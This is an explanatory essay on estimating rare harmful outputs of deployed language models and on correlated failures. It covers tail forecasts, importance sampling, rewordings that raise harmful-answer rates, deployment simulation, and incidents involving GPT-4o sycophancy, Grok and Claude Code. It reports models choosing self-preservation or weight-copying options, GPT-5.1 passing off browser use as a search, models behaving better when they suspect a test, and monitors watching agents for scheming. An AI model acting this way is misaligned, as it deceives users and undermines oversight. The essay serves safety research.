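| 1 in a million | −1.00 | 6.5% |
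| 1 in a billion | 0.21 | 45% |

No query in the test has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behavior, but the riskiest of a billion queries is forecast to produce it almost half the time. If the same line describes all the queries, p is about 1.3 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% of queries account for more than 90% of it.

The example also shows how fragile a long forecast is. If the top 0.1% of queries reached only 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for a billion queries would drop from 45% to 2%. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries cover one factor of ten in rarity, and a forecast for a billion queries extends the line over six more factors of ten.

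The researchers forecast the aggregate risk by simulating a deployment. They draw n elicitation probabilities at random, taking the ordinary ones from the test and the extreme ones from the line, and put them into the formula above.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic's main experiment used requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers drew test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, made forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecasts with what the larger sets contained. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained models behind both.

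Most of the measurements are of the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, calculated directly from the token probabilities instead of by sampling answers. This method takes little compute and gives exact values even for tiny probabilities. But many other sentences would convey the same information, so the values are lower than the probability that the model gives some harmful answer.

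They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. They call it the log-normal baseline because the fit amounts to a log-normal distribution for −ln p. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Error of the ten-score line | Error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
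| Worst-query risk, all test sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 50 on average, and the baseline's by about 250. For the behavior frequency, the researchers used the probability of a telling keyword rather than the whole sentence. There the line was off by a factor of six and the baseline by about 11,000. The baseline got worse with more test queries. It fits the bulk of ordinary queries well, but they contain little information about the extremes.

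The average error of a factor of 50 comes mostly from a minority of bad forecasts. The line came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a company to release a model it should have held back. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline underestimated it in 72%. In a separate experiment on how to divide a budget for automated attacks between two models, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they reached. If that continues at larger scales, a forecast for billions of queries would probably overestimate the risk,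 though nobody has checked.

The researchers also ran a smaller version in which they sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times on each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a telling keyword. The highest elicitation probabilities again often followed a roughly straight line. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

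### System prompts and choices about power

The experiment with occupational system prompts is closer to ordinary use than the chemical and biological queries, which came from a simulated attacker. Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts that gave the assistant an occupation and some personality. Under each one, the model being tested answered multiple-choice questions with two options, one of them misaligned. Some questions tested for power-seeking. Others tested for self-preservation, such as whether the model would recommend changes that would temporarily shut it down. A third group asked about copying its own weights or important information outside its developer's control. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option.

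The forecasts of the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Forecasting is harder and more useful when no system prompt in the test pushes the model past 50%, so that the developer has seen no misaligned choice. In that case, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that would push the model past 50% were off by a factor of about 11, compared with about 12,600 for the baseline.

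This bears directly on the anchoring claim, because nobody was attacking the model. System prompts that set only a job and a manner reversed its choice about power or survival, and such prompts were rare enough for a small test to miss. A popular product uses one system prompt for millions of messages, so if that prompt were one of the rare bad ones, all of those messages would be exposed to it.

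However, the answers are weak evidence of how the model would act, partly because choosing an answer about avoiding shutdown has no consequences for it. The researchers also caution that the questions were synthetic and fairly few, and that a choice between two options may not reflect what the model would do in an open-ended situation.

The researchers also acknowledge limits to their forecasts. Their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require generating billions of queries. They expect the line to extend to that scale but have not shown that it does. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source in every experiment. Real attackers change their queries in response to the model, and users find new uses for it, so a line fitted to past traffic can't predict new kinds of queries.

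### Asking the same thing 10,000 times

Unlike the forecasts, which deal with differences between queries, Angell and colleagues' experiment looks at repeated answers to the same query. Five small open models answered 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer (greedy decoding) | 10,000 sampled answers |
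|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which of two models appears safer can depend on how many times each request is sampled. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

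Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82.1% of the requests in 10,000 attempts each. By the rule of three, the elicitation probability of such a request is below about 3 in 10,000, but that upper bound is still far from zero. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer is also very sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, it would record at least one harmful answer for almost 10% of the requests that the model always answered safely. An error of that size could account for about half of Olmo's 17.9% but hardly any of Llama's figure.

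The rates don't apply to ordinary traffic or to frontier models, because the requests were openly harmful and the models are small and answer without reasoning first.

### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings kept the meaning and were not attempts to get past a refusal, but they shifted the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. The table compares two of the original requests, each with the riskiest of its 25 rewordings.

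| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

In the first row, one of the rewordings is 300 million times as likely to produce a harmful answer as the original. If users were equally likely to choose each of the 26 wordings, the average probability of a harmful answer would be at least 6 in 100,000, more than ten million times the probability for the original alone. A developer who tested only the original would conclude that Phi-4 practically never answers this request harmfully, but that conclusion would not hold for users who phrase it differently.

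The comparison uses the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical one has a much smaller effect. The study could check the estimation method behind the table's smallest numbers against direct counts only down to about one in 10,000, so the 5 × 10⁻¹² may be off by a large factor. Qwen's 0 presumably means the method found no harmful answer, since the model can in principle produce any string. The figures for the risky rewordings are more reliable. When the researchers sampled answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates in the ordinary way, it took fewer attempts to get a harmful one, as the estimates implied.

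The study then used its estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to accurately predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting for new requests. The split appears to have been random across rewordings, and if so, nearly every rewording in the second group had another rewording of the same request in the first.

### Estimating what is too rare to count

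Those tiny numbers come from importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that produces the behavior more often and then corrects for the difference. It weights each bad answer x by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of x under the deployed model and Q(x) is its probability under the second model.

Suppose the second model gives a bad answer 20% of the time, and the deployed model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. About 100 of 500 answers from the second model will be bad. Each is weighted by 1/10,000, so the estimated rate of bad answers from the deployed model is 0.2/10,000, or 2 in 100,000. If the tester had drawn the 500 answers from the deployed model instead, they would have had a 99% chance of seeing no bad answers.

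Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed about 500 to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. But the second model may misbehave in different ways from the deployed one. If it hardly ever produces a kind of bad answer that the deployed model does produce, the sample will usually contain no answers of that kind, and the estimate will usually be too low.

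Three later or parallel papers try to improve on this. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, February 2026) uses tools from statistical physics. Their program cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors unusual texts. Repeating this thousands of times gradually leads to texts that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The program samples from a distribution proportional to P(x) · exp(−λφ(x)), where φ measures the property of interest and λ sets how strongly to favor it. The target distribution of KL-penalized training has the same form, with the reward divided by β in place of −λφ.

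The researchers present their work as the first complete rare-event analysis of a language model, including estimates of the statistical error. They studied a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and looked for stories that were very hard to read or had unusually high or low probability. They did not study harmful outputs. They expect the same analysis of a commercial model to require a broad collaboration.

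In September, Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). They train the second model to produce the event, with a penalty that keeps it close enough to the original model for the correction to stay reliable. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need examples of the event to start with.

The paper's main contribution on how rare an output can be is a set of events with known probabilities. Each event is that a given word appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The model assigns the word a probability at every position. Adding these probabilities along a text sampled normally from the model, and stopping if the word occurs, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. If a word has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 positions, the total is one in a billion. Estimating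 that probability with a 10% error by counting occurrences would take about 100 billion texts.

For words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was typically more than 5,000 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the second model. When three particular words had to appear, it was at most about 35 times as efficient, although those events were also less rare. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, direct sampling was about 60 times as efficient as the method. The models were GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters.

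*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a second model. The deployed model writes many answers in parallel, and a program pauses it at intervals. Suppose 2 of 100 half-finished answers look as if they might turn out badly. The program replaces those 2 with 50 copies that share their weight, so each copy counts as a 25th of an answer. It also reduces the other 98 answers to 50, which share the weight of the 98. The model then continues all 100. The total weight never changes, and the estimate is the weight of the answers that end badly.

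The gains so far are small. On a story-writing model and an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was roughly twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that scored unfinished texts only by how toxic they already were did worse than direct sampling. The paper reports errors as low as 1% against a reference value, but that value came from about a million stories, of which only about 13 would be expected to be toxic, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, the method's estimates were closer to the reference than those from Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples.

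Its main advantage is that a tester can reuse the samples after changing the definition of harm, which is useful because companies often revise their rules on harmful content. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story so that its true probability rose from 4 to 29 in 100,000, the versions guided by the model's internal states estimated 28 or 29 from the old samples. The older methods estimated 11 or 12, because they had searched only for the original event.

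Another shortcut extrapolates a trend instead of applying a correction. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri measured how often intermediate models between Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as the models approached the original, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate. They tested the method on requests that the original model had refused in all 100 attempts. It distinguished requests the original model would grant at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not, about as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many answers. The test measured how well the method sorts requests, not how accurately it estimates their rates, and they warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

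They also point out that when each sample in Anthropic's forecasts is a different query, the pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities may reflect the variation among queries in the collection more than the spread of the model's answers. A different collection could then have a different line for the same model.

### Rates from real traffic

Only the companies that run models can measure how often the models misbehave in actual use. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation. The method takes past conversations with users, replaces the original reply with one from a new model, and counts how often the new reply shows an undesired behavior. Before measuring the real rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of behavior, including lying about tool use and producing disallowed sexual content.

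The blog summary *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the data included about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about ten.

These forecasts are far better than any from synthetic queries, partly because the method only has to predict what changes from one model to the next on familiar kinds of queries. According to a forum post about the study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall 92% of the time among behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. A test with deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, close to the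 50% expected from guessing. Such comparisons can involve few cases. In OpenAI's paper of the same name, the simulation came closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases where a behavior's rate changed by a large amount.

The paper also reports that models suspected they were being tested about as often in replayed conversations as in real traffic, which was not true of traditional evaluations. That makes the rates measured from replays more believable, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

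The factor of 1.5 is an error relative to the true rate, so nobody can work out the true rate from it. A sample of 1.3 million conversations is also too small to learn much about very rare behavior. If OpenAI checked one reply in each, a behavior that never appeared could still have a rate of about 2 in a million.

The simulation did reveal one new behavior, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. The deception is trivial, but it is odd for a model that supposedly stays close to human text, since few people are likely to have described doing this. It more likely came from training on tool use, though the summary doesn't give a cause.

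OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own employees use. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which the company reserves for signs such as "coherent scheming". The rate of moderate alerts was at most one in 10,000 if the monitor examined 10 million trajectories, and at most one in 100,000 if it examined 100 million. Even with the lower total, the absence of severe alerts puts their rate below about 3 in 10 million.

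That is the strongest evidence from real use on the defenders' side, and it concerns agents, which have more opportunity to do damage than chatbots. But it depends on how reliably the monitor detects incidents. OpenAI says the monitor caught every incident that employees reported separately, but this check can't reveal deceptions that both the monitor and the employees missed. Programmers at an AI company are also friendlier users than the public.

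### What the measurements say about anchoring

Nobody has measured the probability of a harmful output down to 10⁻⁹ by counting. For each study of single prompts, the table lists the rarest events that had an independent check.

| Study | Event | Rarest probability with a check | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answer | about 10⁻⁴ | Counting in 10,000 answers |
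| Pernice and Aranguri | Compliance with a harmful request | about 10⁻⁵ | Counting in 100,000 answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic story | about 10⁻⁵ | Counting in a million stories |
| Yang and colleagues | A given word appears | about 10⁻⁹ | Calculation from token probabilities |

Only the last row reaches the low rates that matter for a service with a billion queries a day, and it concerns a word, which is much easier to define than a threat or a lie. A company with that much traffic could in principle count harmful answers that occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹, but it would need a nearly perfect judge.

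Researchers had to elicit misbehavior to observe it at all, which gives the anchoring claim some support. Angell and colleagues tested for flattery and invented facts with leading questions because they considered the chance of such an answer to a typical harmless prompt negligible. The highest rates in all these studies were for queries that ask for something harmful. No study here found a model responding to an ordinary question with something monstrous. The regularity of the tail also helps the claim's defenders, since a developer can plan for a risk that grows predictably.

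But low rates are not always evidence for anchoring to the prior. Dorman and colleagues note that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs frequently, and that post-training and other safeguards make those outputs improbable. When Olmo-3-7B refuses a harmful request thousands of times in a row, it is probably because training moved it away from its prior, and a model held closer to the prior would likely do worse. The defenders' claim is about acts that people would hardly ever describe or commit, in contexts that don't invite them, and these studies mostly didn't measure such cases.

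A direct test would compare the deployed model's per-query probability p of a rare bad output with the pretrained model's base rate b on the same queries. The estimation methods could supply both numbers for a small open model today. If p were at most a few times b for many kinds of rare output, the deployed model would be behaving as though a ratio bound held, which is far more than a small KL divergence can establish. If some outputs had become a million times more likely, a developer would know which ones to look for.

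## Correlated outputs: one model and shared system prompts

Whether a service's bad outputs arrive one at a time or all in the same week depends on the correlation between outputs, or how much one bad output raises the chance that others are bad too. The average number of bad outputs is the same either way, so even an exact value for the per-query probability p would not show which pattern to expect.

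### When two answers are independent

Many queries share a configuration, which consists of the model's weights, the system prompt, the tools and the sampling settings. Two answers are conditionally independent given their contexts and the configuration, because software draws each with fresh random numbers. If the two queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both answers are bad is p₁ · p₂. Agents that read one another's outputs complicate this, since one agent's draw then changes another's context.

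Outputs are correlated when the configuration can vary. Suppose a company adds a line to its system prompt, and there is an even chance that the line is harmless or that it makes 2% of answers rude. An observer who doesn't know which kind of line it is should expect any given answer to be rude with a 1% chance. After seeing one rude answer, the observer knows that the line is the bad one, and the chance for the next answer rises to 2%. It rises because both answers came from the same system prompt, not because the first influenced the second.

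Let θ be the failure rate under the configuration that happens to be running, and p the average of θ over all the configurations that might have been running. The correlation between any two answers is then

ρ = Var(θ) / ( p · (1 − p) )

In the example, θ is either 0 or 0.02, so its variance is 0.0001 and ρ is about 0.01. If θ is certain, the variance is zero and so is the correlation.

Bad outputs are correlated when risky queries arrive together, for example when thousands of people paste the same jailbreak on the day it spreads. If each query arrives independently from the same traffic, a mixture of safe and risky queries affects only the average probability of a bad output. A shared cause, meaning a feature that raises the probability of a bad output for many queries at once, can therefore be in the contexts as well as in the configuration.

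### The same average in clusters

At a billion queries a day and a p of 10⁻⁹, independent failures give a 63% chance of at least one bad output in a day. Suppose instead that all failures come from one kind of flaw. Each day's configuration has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the flaw, which makes one query in a thousand fail. The average p is still 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, and the expected count is still one failure a day. But the chance of any failure on a given day falls to about one in a million, and if the flaw is present, about a million answers fail.

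A large service changes its configuration more often than that, and companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts. With 1,000 independent changes a day, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of a flaw, there are 365,000 changes a year. The chance that at least one of them introduces a flaw is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^365,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.365) ≈ 31%

If each changed configuration serves a thousandth of the traffic for a day, a flaw causes about 1,000 failures, and the average p is again 10⁻⁹. The table compares four services that all average 365 failures a year.

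| How failures occur | Chance of any failure in a year | Failures per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Each query fails independently | almost 100% | 1 |
| 1,000 new configurations a day, each serving a million queries | 31% | about 1,000 |
| One new configuration a day for the whole service | 0.04% | about 1 million |
| One configuration all year | 0.0001% | about 365 million |

When answers share an uncertain failure rate θ with average p, the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one bad output, is no higher than it would be if failures were independent with probability p. For a given θ, the chance that n answers are all acceptable is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This function is convex in θ, so its average over the possible values of θ is at least as high as its value at p.

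Whether clusters are worse depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If every failure does the same damage, all four services in the table do the same expected harm. If a single failure would be an irreparable disaster, clustering makes the service safer, because most years then pass without a failure. Clustering makes the service more dangerous if harm begins only when many failures coincide, such as when false medical advice sends more people to hospitals than the hospitals can treat. With independent failures averaging one a day, the chance of more than 1,000 on the same day is below one in 10²⁵⁰⁰. If the whole service uses a single configuration each day, that chance is about one in a million.

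### How much a clustered test is worth

Correlation also reduces how much a tester learns from a given number of answers. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ the correlation between two answers in the same cluster. They use it to work out honest margins of error and to decide how many separate clusters a survey needs. The formula comes from adding up variances. Each answer contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and also shares a covariance of ρ · p(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster.

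Suppose a tester writes ten system prompts, samples 1,000 answers under each, and finds that ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 999 · 0.05, or about 51, so the 10,000 answers are equivalent to only about 196 independent ones. The margin of error is about seven times as wide as it would be if all 10,000 were independent. Sampling more answers under the same ten prompts barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 10/0.05, or 200. Sampling one answer under each of 10,000 prompts would avoid the problem.

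The design effect is much less useful for rare flaws. For the service with a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw each day, ρ is about 0.001, but with a billion answers in the cluster the design effect is a million, so the standard deviation of the daily count is about 1,000 instead of the 1 expected from independent answers. A tester could not discover this from the data, because almost every test would include only sound configurations and the estimate of ρ would be zero.

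### Not knowing p

Even when a model's weights are fixed, its outputs are correlated for anyone who doesn't know its failure rate. Suppose the anchoring argument implies that the probability p of some extreme output is 10⁻¹², and a company is 99% sure that the argument is right. Suppose also that p is 10⁻⁶ if the argument is wrong. The average p is then about 10⁻⁸, or 10,000 times what the argument implies, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong.

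At a billion queries a day, the expected count is ten a day, but that averages a 99% chance of one such output every 2.7 years with a 1% chance of about 1,000 every day. Spreading the queries over millions of users doesn't reduce this risk, because a mistake about how pretraining affects rare outputs applies to every user's queries.

Real traffic quickly settles uncertainty about the failure rate p if failures are easy to recognize. If p were one in a million, the chance of a billion answers without a failure would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a day with a billion answers and no failures practically rules out that rate. But this is evidence only about the configuration that produced the answers, and p may change after an update.

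### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI had retrained the model with several changes at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

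The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for four to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality can't suit all of them. The company has not said how many of them received a reply from the faulty version. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion queries a day by that July, so the number of affected replies could well be in the billions.

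OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the update to a small share of users to compare it with the old version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably helped cause the problem, so a larger test would have given the same misleading result more precisely.

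Flattery is common in human writing, so a model can become much more flattering without leaving the range of ordinary text. A guarantee about rare outputs would not have covered the update, because the update changed the typical reply.

### The changes to Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of HBO's streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone changed the bot's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission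 that the change had bypassed its review process.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI did not say how many users had received one. It promised stricter checks on prompt changes, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its system prompts so that outsiders could comment on every change. Engadget also notes that xAI had blamed an unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Bad changes can therefore come in clusters too, if the same weak review process lets several through. The earlier calculation that gave 31% assumes that bad changes occur independently.

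In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI apologized and blamed outdated code in an update, which made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. NDTV reports that the update was active for 16 hours and that, according to xAI, the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Here, too, xAI did not say how many users were affected.

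Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI identified as the cause after testing Grok with parts of the prompt removed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". The company said these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

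Those instructions are an awkward case for the anchoring claim. A model trained only to predict text would probably continue a hateful thread with more hate, and the instructions to match the tone and sound human pushed Grok to do the same. The base rate b is already high under such a prompt, so even a strict ratio bound would permit many hateful replies. The effect of the shared prompt also depended on the context, which is why one faulty prompt could produce ugly replies in some threads and harmless ones in others.

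Outsiders have suggested other causes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to xAI's update of Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who also blamed recent prompt changes but said Grok had already used one of the offending phrases hundreds of times. If he is right, the July update may have made an existing tendency much more common.

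### Two quieter cases from 2026

A shared fault can be much harder to spot. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its programming agent, Claude Code, to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, the model put less effort into reasoning by default.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
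- From April 16 to April 20, a line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in final answers.

Anthropic had tested the prompt line internally for weeks and found nothing wrong. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance. The three changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so their combined effect looked like inconsistent deterioration, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic does not say how many users were affected, but says that developers who used its models directly through the API were not.

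One person could hardly notice such a drop. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, someone with 20 tasks would average 4.6 failures instead of 4. A tester would need roughly 3,000 tasks with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The other case has unusually good data on clustering. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT let users choose a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. Responses with that prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all uses of the word "goblin", so on average they used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

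The system prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI found that the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. During training, goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate as in answers with it. OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers as training material, which probably spread the habit further. OpenAI noticed the pattern in November 2025 and retired the personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing the shared prompt didn't remove the habit, because it had become part of the weights and the training data.

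The goblin habit is harmless, but the same mechanism could spread a worse one from a niche configuration, where few people would notice it, to every user of the next model.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using several companies' models would limit the damage from one bad configuration if the models failed on different queries. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, mostly with ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. One model from Google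 and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection.

These shared errors affect tests that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given them too. They also simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some agreement is reasonable, though, when applicants differ in how well they fit the job.

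Later work finds the same pattern on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed some questions that individual models got right.

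*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Three forecasts this correlated contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, according to the design effect formula. For human forecasters, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three forecasts would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. However, the human figures come from other research, and some of the correlation is unavoidable. Two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will both be 60 points too high if it doesn't happen.

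Correlations this large would invalidate a calculation that treats safeguards as independent, and even much smaller ones make it badly wrong. If two filters each miss one bad answer in 1,000 and the correlation between their misses is 0.1, both miss about one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their misses were independent.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this agreement reflects similarity between models. If two models are each right on 80% of questions, and independent of each other, they will be both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. If instead both always get the easier half of the questions right, and each independently gets 60% of the harder half right, they will agree on 76% of the questions and both be wrong on 8% instead of 4%, even though only the difficulty of the questions connects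 them.

When Jo and colleagues adjusted the leaderboard data for difficulty, most of the apparent correlations shrank, and some turned slightly negative. They estimated a separate difficulty for each answer option, so the adjustment also covers wrong answers that every model tends to choose. But a second experiment showed that this method can hide real similarity. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, because the calculation attributed any mistake that all of these models shared to difficulty. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. They also proved that any pattern of agreement can look like conditional independence if the analyst allows enough hidden factors.

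The dispute bears on why models fail together, but whatever the reason, someone who asks one of the hard questions gets little protection from asking a second model.

Evidence on open-ended answers is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models and found more than two clusters on all 12 topics. It also criticizes the earlier study for comparing answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which are bound to be less alike, and for having no human answers for comparison.

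*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a review of the literature on shrinking variety, reports that studies most consistently identify post-training as the main cause. If that is right, a deployed model varies less than its prior does, and it is misleading to treat a billion of its answers as the work of many different writers.

### Noticing and fixing a shared fault

The comparison with a crowd matters because the anchoring claim relies on averaging. Suppose a million people each independently answer a question, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous mistake. They will make about 1,000 mistakes, give or take 30, and different people will make different ones. A model anchored to those people could have the same chance of a mistake per answer, but a shared cause could produce no mistakes on most days and a very large number on a few. The crowd's total is predictable because of the law of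 large numbers, which gives no such guarantee for a single configuration.

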